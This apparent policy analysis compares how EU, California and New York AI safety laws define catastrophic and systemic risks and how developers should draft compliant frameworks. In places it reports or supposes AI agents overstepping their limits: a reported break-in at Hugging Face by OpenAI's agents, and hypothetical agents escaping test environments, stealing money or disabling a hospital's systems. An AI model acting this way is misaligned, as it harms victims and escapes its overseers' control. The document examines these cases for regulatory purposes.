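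A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, individually and overall. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The provider explains its reasoning to the AI Office in two documents. It sends the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the model's release, it also sends a Model Report with "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and include evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the justification in an interim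 report.

The Code does not require the AI Office's approval before a model is released. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

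A provider that follows its own criteria can still breach the Act. The Code's objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

### Whether providers should set their own limits

The main advantage of this approach is that it covers harms that can't be measured in casualties or property damage. If a government used a model to hold millions of deceptive conversations with voters before an election, it could change the result without injuring anyone or damaging anything. The Code requires providers to plan for this risk, which would not count as catastrophic under California or New York law.

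Tiers are also easier to use before release than a death count, because a developer can test how many novices complete a dangerous task with the model's help but can't test whether the model will cause 51 deaths. The California and New York laws also require developers to describe capability thresholds, but let them choose the levels.

The drawback is that providers can choose different limits. If another company starts its third tier at 60%, it can release the model from the earlier example with only second-tier safeguards. Both companies could follow the Code's procedure, but the more cautious one would bear the extra cost.

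Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code leaves providers to justify criteria they set themselves but doesn't settle what counts as an adequate justification. Some of these choices look technical but depend on values. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have helped but declined. This is a cautious choice because it makes the model look more dangerous. But another company could count refusals as failures, and the difference would mislead an outsider who compared the two scores.

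*The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter, argues more broadly that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers "without adequate oversight". That criticism has been weaker for the most capable models since August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Whether it still holds will depend on how often the AI Office rejects a provider's criteria.

Providers complain that they can't predict what the Office will accept. The Code calls for "appropriate" measures and often for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A limit that looks careful in January could look lax by December if competitors adopt stricter ones. The figures in the state laws give less certainty than they seem to, because they set how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. A developer in California therefore also has to decide whether a 1 in 10,000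 chance of 51 deaths is acceptable, but an EU provider must also work out which harms count.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and require each provider to state and explain its decision on each. This would make providers easier to compare, but it would not stop one from choosing a lax limit. She considers fixed standards unrealistic because the technology changes so fast. A common minimum still seems feasible for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where companies can run the same tests, provided the Commission updates it regularly. The Code's drafters suggested a review about every two years, which would probably be too slow. It is hard to see what a minimum would measure for fundamental rights, so a duty to give reasons may be the best rule available there.

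### Serious incidents

The duty to report serious incidents is separate from the duty to assess systemic risks. Article 55(1), in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lists them as different points. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
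- infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A serious incident does not require harm on a large scale or a link to high-impact capabilities. If a model gives a pharmacist the wrong dose and one patient dies, that is a serious incident, even if the risk is not systemic because older models make the same mistake more often. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon poses a systemic risk before anyone has misused it, when there is no incident to report.

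The two duties are still linked, because a serious incident or a near miss can be a reason to reassess a model and update its report. Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty to incidents that arise from systemic risks. Someone might argue otherwise by citing Recital 115, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, which describes the duty as applying when efforts to prevent risks have failed, but a recital can't add a limit that the article doesn't contain.

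The Act's definition refers to an AI system, while the reporting duty falls on the provider of a model. The Code bridges the gap by asking whether the involvement of the provider's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The model's provider may thus have to report the patient's death even if another company built the pharmacy software. The Code sets these deadlines for the initial report, which run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

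| Result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A provider must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. For models with systemic risk, providers should use the Commission's template of 4 November 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission's September draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers a different duty, which applies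 to high-risk AI systems.

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include them, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A provider whose model weights were stolen could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until the theft causes one of the four listed harms. The deadline would then have little effect, since an attacker may need months to use stolen weights. A framework should commit the provider to reporting any serious breach within five days.

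The same uncertainty affects the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The five-day deadline fits it well because it was a cyberattack, assuming the Act covers models that were being tested. Under the Act's own definition, the break-in would have to be reported only if the damage amounted to serious harm to property or the access to customers' data infringed data-protection law. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

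## Writing definitions that satisfy all three laws

A framework that satisfies all three laws must cover every catastrophic risk under California and New York law and every systemic risk under EU law. The table below applies both definitions to seven hypothetical events. It assumes that all three laws cover the model and that its developer has signed the Code of Practice. Both definitions concern risks, so each row shows whether the developer has to plan for that kind of event.

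| Event | Catastrophic risk in California and New York? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A group makes a nerve agent with a model's expert-level help, and its attack injures 60 people | Yes, if more than 50 of the injuries are serious | Yes, as a chemical weapons risk |
| Criminals use a model to help run a ransomware campaign that costs $2 billion | No, because people direct the attacks | Yes, as cyber offence, if the attacks are large and sophisticated |
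| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion in one theft | Yes | Probably, as cyber offence if it hacks in, or as loss of control if nobody can stop it |
| Unsupervised agents commit 40 separate thefts of $50 million each | Probably not, because no single theft passes $1 billion | Probably, for the same reasons as the single theft |
| A model sends millions of deceptive messages to swing an election | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
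| An agent leaves its test environment and injures nobody | Only if a similar escape could foreseeably cause harm above the thresholds | Yes, as loss of control |
| A model's mistake wipes $5 billion off a company's share price | No, because both laws exclude lost share value | Usually not, unless the fall could spread through financial markets |

### Why the EU definition does not contain the state one

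The EU definition is wider for most of these events. It covers the ransomware campaign and the election operation, which fall outside the state definition, and it covers the escape regardless of how many people a worse one might kill. Whether the 40 thefts meet the state definition depends on how a court counts incidents. If the agents used one flaw in one payment system within an hour, an attorney general could call it a single theft of $2 billion. If they robbed 40 banks over eight months, the developer has the better argument, that these were separate incidents.

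A framework built on the EU definition won't automatically satisfy the states, because the EU definition has conditions that the state laws lack, including a significant impact on the Union market and harm that can spread along the value chain. Suppose a lab gives an in-house agent access to a payment network that only American banks use, and the agent steals $1.2 billion. The state definition covers this risk. In the EU, the lab could argue that the loss would fall on American banks and that the harm couldn't spread along the value chain, because no customer's product has the same access. A signatory still has to assess loss of control for every model, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* directs readers to interpret its list of risks in light of the Act's definition when in doubt. The lab could therefore leave this theft out of its EU assessment, but its state framework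 would still have to cover it.

If last year's models could run an extortion scheme just as well, a provider can also argue that the scheme is not a systemic risk, because the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. That argument fails in California and New York, because their exclusion for public information does not cover a model's conduct. The Code's four specified risks cover extortion, theft, assault and murder only when the crime involves one of those risks, such as hacking or loss of control. A company that copies its definitions from the Code may leave these crimes out.

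The safe approach is to join the two tests with "or", so that a risk counts if it meets either one.

### Four ways to draft

One method is to put both definitions under a single umbrella term and attach every commitment to it:

> "Severe risk" means any risk that is a catastrophic risk under California or New York law, a systemic risk under the EU AI Act, or both.

This clause is short, and it avoids paraphrasing errors because it refers to the laws themselves. But an engineer can't tell from it whether a new hacking ability counts, so the framework still needs thresholds and examples. The clause also attaches the same commitments to every risk. If the company commits to outside testing for severe risks, that commitment covers election manipulation and discrimination as well as nerve agents.

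METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template, uses "systemic risk" as its umbrella term, defined as a risk that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. This definition is wider than the Act's because it leaves out the Union market. Under the template, a company always selects the Code's four specified risks and chooses others by criteria that include whether they could spread across the value chain. A company that used those criteria unchanged might drop the theft from American banks. A new term such as "severe risk" is safer than one that already has a meaning in EU law. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code or SB 53, and it marks which passages come from which text, which is worth copying in any internal draft.

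Another method is to write one very wide definition and apply it everywhere, such as "any serious harm to people, property, rights or society that our models could make more likely". Staff would have only one question to answer, and the definition would survive most changes in the law because it has no casualty figure, no single-incident rule and no condition about human oversight. But it also covers a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose, so the company would have to put that risk through the same tests and release decisions as a biological weapon, or ignore its own framework. Safety teams would spend much of their limited time on risks that none of the three laws regulates, and the states would have more promises to enforce than under any other method.

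A common core with an annex for each legal system avoids much of this. The core contains the tests and safeguards that every regulator expects, and the annexes contain the rest:

> **Core.** For every model these laws cover, we test for and limit the risk that it helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out or assists a major cyberattack, or escapes human control.
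>
> **Annex A: California and New York.** The core and this annex form our frontier AI framework. They cover every catastrophic risk as those states' laws define it, including murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model.
>
> **Annex B: European Union.** The core and this annex form our Safety and Security Framework. They cover every systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, including harmful manipulation. Annex B is not part of our frontier AI framework.

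Each regulator can see which promises concern it, and a change in one law usually means changing one annex. The method can also accommodate new laws, such as the one Illinois has enacted, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. The drawbacks are that the document is longer and someone has to keep the core and the annexes consistent. A court might also disregard the last sentence of Annex B.

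The core in this example includes human-directed attacks, which the state definition leaves out. A cautious lawyer could move them to Annex B, but the company would gain little because the same tests show whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, regardless of who chooses the target.

Finally, a company can write two separate documents, one for the EU and one for both states. This option gives the state attorneys general the least opportunity to enforce the EU promises. It also lets the company publish less of the EU document than of the state one, because the Code asks for only a summary of the framework, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

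Separate American and European documents cause trouble because engineers normally follow one release procedure. If the company promises outside testing before every release in the American document but only for new models in the European one, staff have to know which rule applies, and at least one document may misdescribe what the company does. If the documents set different thresholds, a model could pass under one and fail under the other. Separate documents make most sense for a company that sells different models in Europe and America.

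The core with annexes is the best choice for most developers subject to all three laws. The umbrella clause suits a company that wants the shortest possible text and is willing to apply its full procedure to every systemic risk.

### Whether a state can enforce a promise made for Brussels

The main legal risk of a wide definition comes from a clause in each state law that penalizes a large frontier developer for failing to comply with its own framework, even if the failure harms nobody. California or New York might therefore be able to enforce a promise that the company made only to satisfy the EU.

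Suppose a lab's framework promises to test every major release for its ability to manipulate voters. If the lab skips the test once under pressure to launch, it departs from what it told the EU's AI Office it would do. California's attorney general may also be able to sue, depending on what counts as the "framework".

The lab would argue from the definition. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier AI framework as a developer's written protocols for handling "catastrophic risks", and New York's definition is the same. Swinging an election does not count as a catastrophic risk, so a test for voter manipulation is not a protocol for handling one. The lab could add that the legislature chose a narrow list of harms, and that a state shouldn't penalise a company over a harm outside that list just because the company discussed it in the same document. California's law also encourages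 companies to publish more than the minimum, and a broad reading of the definition would discourage them from doing so.

The attorney general would reply that the penalty applies to a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and that the lab published its promise under that title. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally. In addition, six of the ten items that a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and internal governance, don't mention catastrophic risk.

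SB 53's item on standards requires a developer to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practices into its framework. If a company answers that it follows the Code of Practice, the state could also argue that the Code's measures are now part of the framework. METR's template comes close to this answer. Its stated aim is to "meet or exceed" the Code's requirements, and a footnote to that sentence quotes SB 53's item on standards. A company could avoid the argument by naming the particular measures it has adopted.

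The result would probably depend on which promise the lab broke. The lab has the better argument if it skipped the voter-manipulation test, especially if it made that promise in an annex marked as European. Its argument would be much weaker if it skipped a test of hacking ability that it wrote for the Code, because the same test helps show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack without supervision.

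The state could also enforce promises about governance. In one arrangement the Code describes, the executive who monitors systemic risk is not also responsible for research or products. If a company promises this in its core text and then gives both jobs to one person, it weakens its management of biological weapons risk as much as election risk, and the state could fairly treat that as a breach of the framework.

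Testing schedules create the same risk. METR's template includes lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before the developer gives the model new tools. A company that copied this schedule and then gave its model a new tool without running the tests first would break its own framework. The state laws don't require these particular tests, but they do require a company to run the tests it has promised.

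### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned how to read the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

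OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked that ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

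A clearer "and" would not have settled the dispute, because the parties also disagreed about whether the model met the autonomy condition. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of how well models complete tasks alone.

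A better clause would settle both points in advance, for example: "We apply these safeguards if a model passes the cyber threshold and can complete 10-hour tasks without help. If we can't measure the second ability reliably, we assume the model has it." The company could write in the opposite assumption, and readers would still know about it before the release. The clarification also belongs in the framework because, if it is a material change, an explanation in one model's safety report doesn't satisfy the states' 30-day publication rule.

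### Limiting the exposure

The laws limit how far a company can reduce this risk by promising less. Both states can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each item, and the Code requires measurable risk tiers. A framework that said only "we take appropriate steps" would be hard to breach but would probably not comply.

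It is better to make precise promises and include a procedure for exceptions. For example, a framework could let the chief risk officer approve, in writing, a substitute for a test that is impossible to run, and require the company to describe the substitute in the model's transparency report. A company that follows this procedure still complies with its framework. The procedure needs limits. If managers could waive any test for any reason, the promises would mean little and might mislead the public.

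The Code requires a signatory to estimate when its models will reach higher risk tiers. If a company publishes an estimate of 2028 and reaches the tier in 2027, critics may call the estimate misleading, even though it was not a promise. The company should keep a record of its reasons for the estimate so that it can rely on the states' good-faith exemption. The estimates fit most naturally in the EU annex.

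Signatories should also expect states to take an interest in their compliance records. The Code requires a regular review of the framework, and the review must list "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", so it records the company's failures in its own words. The Code promises confidential treatment for information the AI Office receives, but that doesn't stop a state from demanding the company's copy. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua. A company should still keep good records, since the EU can fine it for failing to manage risk. It should also fix any failures the review finds and record the fixes.

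Marking an annex as European does not protect a company from claims under other state laws, such as the unfair competition law that California is using against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in that case that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A false promise about election testing could lead to a similar claim against a company, wherever it published the promise.

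### Penalties

The three laws set these maximum penalties:

| Law | Who acts | Maximum | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | Missing or non-compliant documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, failure to follow the framework |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as California |
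| New York registration rules | State AI office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | Missing or false disclosure statements, unpaid fees |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaches of the Act's duties |

The penalty in either state depends on the severity of the violation, but neither law specifies how to count violations. If each release counts as one violation, a lab with $15 billion in revenue that skips promised safety tests on four releases could pay at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. If it skipped five tests per release and a court counted all 20 as separate violations, the maximums would rise to $20 million and $58 million. In the EU, the maximum of 3% of turnover would be $450 million.

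The AI Act has higher maximum penalties than the state laws, but no separate penalty for a lab that breaks its own framework. The Commission would have to show that the lab breached the Act itself, for example by failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The skipped tests would be good evidence, but the lab could try to show that it managed the risk in another way. In California or New York, that argument might reduce the penalty, but the lab would still be in breach, so the case is easier to prove there.

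A penalty under one law does not cancel the others, so the lab could face all three regulators over the same tests.

A wide framework also increases the number of failures that safety staff in California can report with legal protection. The whistleblower chapter protects safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the main chapter, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. An engineer who reports a skipped test can therefore be protected even if the test concerned a minor danger. If the company retaliates and the engineer wins in court, the judge can order the company to pay the engineer's legal fees.

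### What the equivalence clauses leave out

Both state laws let a developer satisfy a state duty by following a federal standard, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. The state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets standards for these reports. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets that standard. Failing to meet the standard also violates the state law.

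A state can designate a federal standard only if the standard is substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's reporting rules, and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate text requires both conditions, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents them as alternatives.

Even a designated standard would replace very little. The developer would still have to write, publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, and send summaries of its in-house risk assessments to the state. In New York, it would also have to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it files the original.

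Neither clause mentions foreign law, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not count as a report to California or New York. A Safety and Security Framework also does not count as a frontier AI framework under either state's law. A company may use the same document for both, but each regulator will judge it against its own law.

The same is true in the other direction. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, but a state law is not an international standard. A company can also refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, but only if it has already sent them to the AI Office. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could offer its state framework as evidence of how it manages risk, but the framework wouldn't cover election manipulation or fundamental rights unless the provider had added them.

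Incident reporting shows what this means in practice. If an agent escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the developer has several deadlines:

- 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- two days to tell the AI Office, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, or five days if it was only a serious cybersecurity breach
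- 72 hours to tell New York's AI office
- 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

A company can use one form to collect the information for all these reports. The Code calls for the most information, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the planned response. The states also ask why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved in-house use, so the company can add those two questions to the EU form.

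In the published framework, the company can commit to each law's own deadline for reporting incidents, and it can set itself a two-day target in an internal manual. If the framework promised that the company would report every incident to every regulator within two days, California's 15-day deadline would become two days for that company, because incident response is one of the items the framework must cover.

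### A drafting checklist

1. List every model and in-house version, and note which of the three laws covers each one.
2. Quote the state definition of catastrophic risk in full, including the kinds of conduct, and cite Article 3(65) of the AI Act for systemic risk.
3. Join the two definitions with "or".
4. Match each of the ten state items, and each item the Code requires, to a numbered paragraph. Use New York's wording where the states differ.
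5. State which parts of the document form the frontier AI framework and which form the EU framework.
6. Give every capability threshold a test, a result that triggers safeguards, and a rule for unclear results.
7. Show each promise to the person who will have to carry it out, and ask what would prevent them from doing so.
8. Include a limited procedure for exceptions, with a named person who approves them.
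9. Publish the full state framework. Describe and justify any redactions, and keep the missing text for five years.
10. Give the AI Office the unredacted EU framework within five business days of approving it. The Code requires approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before its release.
11. Run the seven events in the table through the finished text, and check that it gives the right answer for each law.

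The commonest errors come from carrying a rule across from one legal system to another:

- **Adding a casualty figure to the EU definition.** A framework that covers only risks of more than 50 deaths has no place for election manipulation.
- **Using the Union market as a general filter.** This can remove American harms that the states require the framework to cover.
- **Copying the Code's security exemption.** The Code excuses a company from its security commitment for models less capable than one that anyone can download. The state laws have no such exemption for the unreleased weights of a frontier model.
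- **Publishing only a summary.** The Code allows it, but California and New York require the framework itself. The Code also lets a company remove sensitive commercial information, while the states' nearest ground for redaction is the narrower one of trade secrets.
- **Using "catastrophic" and "systemic" as synonyms.** If a paragraph on discrimination calls it a catastrophic risk, the company has weakened its best argument that the states can't enforce that paragraph.
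- **Promising to follow "the state of the art" in the core text.** A state could use a competitor's better test as evidence that the company broke its promise.

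## How published frameworks handle the definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a framework for these laws and also kept an older, voluntary safety policy. Both frameworks cover most of the harms in the state and EU definitions. Their capability thresholds are harder to defend, because companies first wrote such thresholds for voluntary policies aimed at disasters far larger than the 50-casualty events covered by California and New York law.

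### OpenAI's single term for two definitions

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and it covers every model that either law covers. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, and it names California's law and the EU Code but not New York's law.

The published document is the frontier AI framework itself in California, but in the EU it is the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework. This is risky because California requires a company to publish its whole framework, apart from justified redactions. If the EU document includes procedures for testing models for biological weapons risk that the published one omits, California's attorney general could ask why.

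OpenAI sorts the risks into the Code's four categories and adds the state laws' list of crimes to one of them, loss of control. That category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The Code's categories alone might not cover a theft that a model committed unsupervised and without hacking.

OpenAI's definition also includes risks that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The state laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, so a nerve-agent attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet their casualty threshold but not OpenAI's.

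The word "including" before the figure probably closes the gap legally, since lawyers usually read it as introducing examples rather than a complete list. OpenAI has two better arguments. The framework's introduction defines "systemic" to mean catastrophic risks under the California act, which covers the injuries even if a later sentence doesn't repeat them. Its category for chemical and biological attacks has no casualty figure, so it covers the nerve-agent attack anyway.

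The gap could still cause mistakes inside the company. A list that begins with "including" is certain to cover only the items it names. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applies this rule when coding changes to safety frameworks. An engineer deciding whether a scenario is serious enough will look for a number and find 50 deaths. Adding "or serious injuries" would fix this.

### Where OpenAI's text is thinner

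OpenAI's text shows two weaknesses when applied to the seven hypothetical events in the drafting checklist. It handles the ransomware campaign and the thefts correctly because its categories include attacks that people direct and don't require a single incident. The escape from a test environment and the election operation are harder to handle under its wording.

A model's escape fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, but the framework's processes apply to models deployed externally "and in some cases internally", which may exclude a model still in testing. This scope is narrower than the state definition, which covers risks from a model's development, storage and use, and OpenAI's own definition, which repeats those words. The difference matters because, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. A better scope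 would cover every model above the legal thresholds from the start of training.

On election interference, OpenAI names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but calls its approach exploratory and publishes no tiers. The other three categories have three tiers each, although OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because one persuasive message does little harm and a campaign of thousands of accounts shows up in a provider's logs. But monitoring after release can't help a company decide whether to release the model.

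California law permits this omission, but the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. The fuller document that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain the missing tiers. If it doesn't, OpenAI does not meet the Code's requirement.

OpenAI's weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, while all three laws also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. The company explains that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and fissile material, which is very hard to obtain. It adds that it can't fully study these weapons outside a classified setting. This explanation is weaker for radiological weapons, which don't need fissile material.

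To use this framework in New York from January 2027, OpenAI would have to add detail as well as the state's name. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each item, but OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside expertise and may run lighter tests "from time to time". Those phrases leave a state little to enforce, but they also give little detail. The incident section needs less work because OpenAI already promises to report within the required deadlines, which would include New York's 72 hours.

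### Anthropic's legal and voluntary documents

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. In a later post about its voluntary policy, Anthropic named New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code among the requirements it meets through public documents such as the framework. OpenAI has not publicly linked its own framework to New York law.

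The company describes the framework as covering "our frontier models". That phrase alone doesn't make clear whether the framework covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is subject to systemic-risk duties in the EU but is not a frontier model under California or New York law. A compute figure or a reference to each law's definition would make the coverage clearer.

Anthropic has changed how it treats manipulation. Its voluntary policy of May 2025 left out persuasive models because the company considered the danger "not yet sufficiently understood", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework didn't list manipulation either. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed it alongside cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control, and described a tiered system for evaluating models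 against all these risks. According to Zhu, the framework's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

Under the Code, a signatory can't leave out a specified risk on the grounds that the science is immature. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and have doubts about measuring manipulation. Anthropic wrote tiers for manipulation. The tiers may turn out to be crude, but the AI Office can at least ask which one a model is in.

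Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the state laws. In the policy, the term refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and leaves SB 53 to separate compliance documents. Yet when Anthropic proposed a federal law in June 2026, it recommended a definition in line with California's. The term's meaning therefore depends on whether it appears in the company's voluntary policy or its legislative proposal.

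Keeping the documents separate lets a company set ambitious goals without turning them into promises that a state can enforce. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations, which would be an awkward statement in a document whose breach can lead to a penalty. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

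OpenAI separates its legal framework from its voluntary Preparedness Framework less cleanly. It writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary document for more detail on how it governs deployment. Internal governance is one of the ten items that state law requires. An attorney general could therefore argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework. OpenAI could avoid this argument by copying the relevant paragraphs into the legal document and removing the reference.

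California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, including in a voluntary policy kept separate from its legally required framework. If Anthropic's voluntary policy said that it tests its models for biological weapons risks and it didn't, the policy's voluntary status would be no defence.

### METR's example and the other developers

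METR's example framework of 18 November 2025 has a key showing where its passages come from. One category covers the AI Act and the specific contents that the Code requires in a framework. Another covers the Code's general requirement to describe risk processes, and a third covers SB 53. The remaining passages, which include example methods and best practices, come from none of these texts. The key has no category for New York, whose governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

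The previous edition, from August 2025, drew mainly on the Code. When METR added SB 53 as a source, it also added a section on risk reports for internal use, which matches the state laws' requirement that developers send regular summaries of risks from internal use. A company extending an EU framework to California can use the marked passages to find what it needs to add.

METR warns that it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires both, so a company that copied the text unchanged would struggle to convince the AI Office that it complied.

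For other developers, the age of the document matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which sets company policies beside the Code's measures, used these versions:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, from 22 September 2025
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1, from 14 July 2025
- xAI's Risk Management Framework, from 20 August 2025.

All three came out before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and before New York adopted its current text, so they can't show how those companies handle the enacted definitions. By September 2026, Zhu had found four versions of Google DeepMind's framework, five of xAI's, and two each of Meta's and Microsoft's. Readers who rely on a published comparison should check that it used the latest version of each framework.

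METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all four companies use capability thresholds and that xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more than most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most frameworks concentrate on weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour. Several developers added harmful manipulation in 2025, and a minority of frameworks address other risks, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, so they can't treat manipulation as optional. A voluntary policy limited to weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour would cover most of the state definition, apart from some unsupervised crimes, but it would not cover all of the EU one.

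### Thresholds built for larger disasters

Companies set some of their capability thresholds for very large disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its thresholds to severe harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model could fall below a threshold correctly set for disasters of that size and still help someone injure 60 people.

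Whether this happens depends on how the company words the threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It sets no minimum size for the attack, which might hurt 60 people or 6,000. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 requires enough help with attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that helps with many moderate attacks might not reach it.

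*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and notes that the same model can reach OpenAI's "high" cyber threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Capability wording is safer under the state laws because the developer doesn't first have to prove how bad an attack would be.

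OpenAI reused some of its voluntary thresholds in the legal framework. Tier 2 of the weapons category now covers help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, in almost the same words as the voluntary threshold. Tier 1 covers models that give only minor help, or that lower barriers for experts, and its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. An experienced chemist with that kind of help might be able to injure more than 50 people. OpenAI would need evidence beyond the tier descriptions to show that a Tier 1 model doesn't contribute materially to such an attack.

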